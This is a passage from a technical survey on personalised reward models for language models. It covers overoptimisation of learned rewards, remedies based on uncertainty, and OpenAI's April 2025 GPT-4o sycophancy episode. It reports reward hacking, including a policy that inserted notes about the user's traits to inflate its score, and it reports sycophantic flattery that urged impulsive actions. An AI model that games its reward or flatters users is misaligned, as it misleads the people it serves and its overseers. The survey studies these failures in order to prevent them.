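*From Weights to Words* comes closer to a solution, because the ten weights fully determine the person's reward, so changing one necessarily changes the scores. However, each name may not fit its direction, because the regression only approximates the language model's judgments. A direction labelled "humour" could also track how recent a film is.

Another remedy is to train a model to write descriptions that predict behaviour on their own. *RLPF* (2024) trains a language model to summarise a user's past activity, and rewards the summary's content only when a second model, which sees only that summary, correctly predicts what the user does next. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) adds a second reward for profiles that also work well once a network has converted them into a vector, so that one text can serve both a human reader and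 a ranking system. This training ensures that a description is informative about the person's behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that the person would recognise or accept the description, and the film experiment suggests that a developer has to measure that separately.

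## What goes wrong when a system is optimised for a poorly known reward?

Most tests of personal rewards measure how well the rewards predict choices between existing responses. But a system that optimises a reward searches for responses that score highly, and it tends to find ones whose scores are too high.

### From a reward to behaviour

The simplest way to act on a personal reward is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system generates $n$ responses to a request, scores each with the person's reward and returns the highest-scoring one.

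A system can also steer generation word by word, raising the probability of words that tend to lead to a higher reward. Suppose the language model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the second leads to a reward that is 1 higher on average. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 1, the system multiplies the second word's probability by $e$, which brings it to about 0.64 after rescaling. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) also lists methods that mix the predictions of several language models, each trained for a different aim. Steering can be slow, because weighing ten candidate words at each of 200 steps requires 2,000 scores for one answer. A reward model trained on complete responses may also misjudge unfinished ones.

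The third way is to train a policy that takes the user vector as an input, as Poddar and colleagues did for simulated robots. Developers train this policy only once, but it then has to respond sensibly to vectors that were not in its training data. They could also train a separate policy for each person.

| Method | Work for each new user | Work for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Estimate a user vector | Write and score $n$ responses |
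| Word-by-word steering | Estimate a user vector | Score several words at every step |
| One policy with the user vector as input | Estimate a user vector | Write one response |
| A separate policy for each user | Train a policy | Write one response |

Estimating a user vector is fast. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an encoder takes 0.6 milliseconds per person, while methods that fit the weights step by step take 83 to 114. For a million people, that is 10 minutes compared with 23 to 32 hours. Training a separate policy for each user takes far longer. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the ordinary method took 22 hours to train policies for 100 simulated users of simple running and hopping robots, or about 13 minutes each. At that rate, a million users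 would take 25 years.

Kim and Choi also point out that an accurate reward can still be hard to optimise from a given starting policy. Their method trains policies for the easier users first, then uses them as starting points for the harder ones. Simulated users were 1.2 to 2.1 times as satisfied with this method as with the best alternative. Kalra and colleagues' kitchen robot showed a similar gap between prediction and behaviour. Without rater labels, it rarely did the job the user wanted.

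### Why the highest score is often too high

Suppose that the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and that each estimated reward contains an independent error. Errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so let their spread be 2 after 10 comparisons, 1 after 40 and 0.5 after 160. The response that best-of-n picks then has these rewards on average:

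| Comparisons | Best of 16: estimated | Best of 16: true | Best of 1,000: estimated | Best of 1,000: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 160 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A response can have the highest estimate because it is very good or because its error is large and positive, and the search tends to select both kinds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for this case. On average, the true reward is the estimate multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true rewards. After 10 comparisons that share is 1/(1 + 4), or one-fifth, so four-fifths of the apparent gain is error.

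More candidates still help in this example, though less than the estimates suggest. With a personal reward they can also do harm, because a mistake in the user vector affects the score of every response. For example, the earlier user's weights on detail and warmth are −1 and 0.5, but a few noisy answers might lead the system to infer 1 and 0.5. If the two features vary independently among the candidates, each with a spread of 1, and the system picks the response it scores highest, the user's true reward is 1.2 lower than for an average response with 16 candidates, and 2.2 lower with 1,000.

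A learned reward can also be wrong about responses outside the range of the comparisons it was fitted to. Suppose someone likes warmth up to a level of 3, but has only compared responses with levels between 0 and 2. They always chose the warmer one, so a reward that is a weighted sum of features keeps rising with warmth, even past 3. A search for high-reward responses might then find one at level 6, which this person likes no more than one at level 0. Liu and colleagues warn that optimisation moves a policy towards such unfamiliar responses.

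### How far a reward can be pushed

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used its choices on 90,000 pairs of responses to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

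As optimisation continued, the proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ measures how quickly errors overtake it ($\beta$ is not the penalty strength here). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

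Proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were hardly better than chance. That threshold is for training a whole reward model, so in a personalised method it applies to the shared network, not to each person's vector. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods without a separate reward model.

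These studies did not establish how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that with $M$ comparisons and a KL limit of $K$, the achievable gain in reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Raising $K$ much beyond $\log M$ therefore brings little benefit and risks overoptimisation. Experiments to test this used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies trained on $M$ = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The highest gold scores closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

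Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so we can convert the limit to a number of candidates. If the rule held for ten comparisons, $K$ should be about $\ln 10$, or 2.3, which corresponds to the best of 26. This is a very rough guide, because the theory is for large datasets and treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, and because a personal reward also draws on features learned from other people. Still, it suggests that a system should optimise much less strongly for someone who has given little feedback than it could with a well-trained pooled reward.

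A policy often exploits a simple flaw in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimisation to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained to personalise answers learned to mention the user's traits explicitly, for example in a short note after the answer. This raised the score a lot but hardly improved the answer. The researchers switched to a generative reward model and found it harder to exploit. People might well dislike such notes, as they disliked heavy use of personal information in the earlier study of real ChatGPT questions.

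### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered and agreed with users too much, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

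OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Stored memories about users sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general.

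OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' positive reactions, and later called that decision wrong. In its first public explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all.

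OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery. It is better evidence that people's immediate approval is a limited measure of how well an answer serves them. The new reward signal and the user trial both depended heavily on immediate reactions, so the trial was poorly suited to catching answers that people enjoyed but were badly served by. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may like hearing that the plan is brave, and learn only months later whether the advice was good. Pairwise comparisons have the same weakness, although they do show the person an alternative.

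### Would personal rewards flatter people more?

Raters prefer agreeable responses, but less strongly than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how agreeable the responses were in three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's comparisons, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries, built to study diverse values.

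Agreeing with the user is often right, and the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much a reward favours flattery therefore depends on which people developers ask, what they ask about and how they ask it.

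Policy training magnifies even a weak preference. If two responses differed only in agreement, the choices in Anthropic's data would imply a reward gap of about 0.35. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the best policy would then produce the agreeing response about 35 times as often as the other.

With a pooled reward, everyone gets the resulting flattery. A personal reward could spare people who dislike flattery, because their choices would give agreement a negative weight. But people who enjoy flattery would get more of it than under a pooled reward, and some of them may be the people it harms most. Even someone who wants to be corrected may choose the agreeable response when they are wrong, because they don't know they are. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the reward model's estimated uncertainty without correcting this mistake.

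The experiments closest to this question gave models information about a user, not a reward learned from the user's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile, placed directly before a question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Earlier conversation with a different invented user also raised inappropriate agreement, so information about the current user's views can't be the whole cause.

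In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave several models a memory profile of each person and asked them for advice on personal conflicts. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalised advice was more emotionally supportive but less likely to accept the user's framing of a problem.

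Personalisation therefore doesn't have to lead to flattery, and the result for GPT-5.1 suggests that developers can prevent some of it. But a personal reward fitted to quick reactions would reward whatever pleases that person, so it would probably make flattery worse for at least some users.

### Acting less confidently

One remedy is to keep track of how uncertain the user vector is. The method of Lee and colleagues, variational reward factorization (VRF), represents each person by a bell curve that narrows as comparisons accumulate. It uses this curve to set the person's weights on several shared rewards. When those rewards disagree about a pair of responses, VRF makes a less confident prediction:

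$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward gap and $s$ is the spread of the gaps that the shared rewards give. A gap of 2 means an 88% chance of choosing A if the rewards agree, but 78% if the spread is 2. On PRISM, the average error in such probabilities was 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. VRF also did better than other personal methods in a best-of-n test on people with only three to five comparisons. However, it still chose the response with the highest estimated reward, so the test shows that tracking uncertainty can improve the estimates, not that the system acted cautiously.

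A cautious system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reward estimate. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2 with an error spread of 1.5, and B has 1.2 with a spread of 0.3. Subtracting one spread leaves 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, so the system picks B. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, a policy trained on the ordinary estimate can fail where one trained on a cautious estimate succeeds. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the relevant responses well enough.

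Developers often measure uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this as a practical remedy, and Aouad and colleagues cite experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, but a personal method could use little compute to compare many plausible user vectors on the same features. This comparison would not reveal a mistake in the features themselves, such as a bias towards apologies that affects everyone's reward. Scoring responses by the low end of raters' rewards, as in the earlier jailbreak test, is also cautious, but that test used a pooled model.

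Penalising uncertainty makes a system slow to discover that someone likes something new. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) instead adds a bonus for uncertainty, because the system learns more from trying an uncertain option. A system could use the bonus when choosing questions and the penalty when choosing answers.

Developers can also start from the pooled reward and adjust it for each person only as far as the evidence supports. Suppose people's true rewards typically differ from the pooled reward by 0.5, and the system's estimate of this difference is typically off by 1. If both the differences and the errors follow bell curves, the best estimate of a person's reward is the pooled reward plus only 20% of the estimated difference, because 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. If the typical error falls to 0.25, the share rises to 80%.

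Barreto and colleagues' simulation gives some support for this, since a personal reward learned from five or fewer comparisons predicted choices worse than the pooled one. Some methods already start new people from the average, but the tests described earlier measured whether this improves predictions, not whether it protects people under strong optimisation. The disadvantage falls on people with unusual tastes. In the college-aid example, a low-income student would not hear about the grant until they had given enough answers.

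### Asking more questions and setting limits

Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with new comparisons before each, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$. For a personal reward, the person has to supply those comparisons.

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign, a method that asks further questions, on real people. It generates a fixed pool of responses to one request and keeps track of every user vector that fits the person's answers. It asks the person to compare the current favourite with the response that could beat it by the most under any of those vectors. UserAlign can stop when no other response could be better by more than a set amount, though the human trial used a fixed number of questions.

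In the trial of 960 participants, those who judged food suggestions by their own tastes preferred UserAlign's choice to the model's default answer 79% of the time after 5 questions and 86% after 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 73% and 77%. A random response from the pool beat the default only 44% of the time, so most of the benefit came from asking questions at all rather than from how UserAlign chose them.

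Overoptimisation is limited here because the pool held only 20 responses and the person directly compared the leading ones. But UserAlign starts again with each request, so the person answers ten questions to get one good dinner suggestion. It also assumes every answer is correct, which makes it fast but means one careless choice can rule out the person's true tastes.

Finally, developers can set limits that no personal reward may override. For example, a system could discard responses that fail a shared check for safety or accuracy, then use the personal reward to choose among the rest. This would protect people from an inaccurate user vector, and from an accurate one that favours harmful answers. The "personalization tax" that Dong and colleagues measured is a reason to keep such checks separate from the personal reward.

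A check for flattery could use the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built, which accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. It matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. A policy trained hard against it could still learn to exploit the other 8%. Someone also has to choose the limits, and strict limits override users who have good reasons to want something different.

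After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good. This rule applies to whole models, and none of the experiments described here tested a personal reward under a fixed limit.
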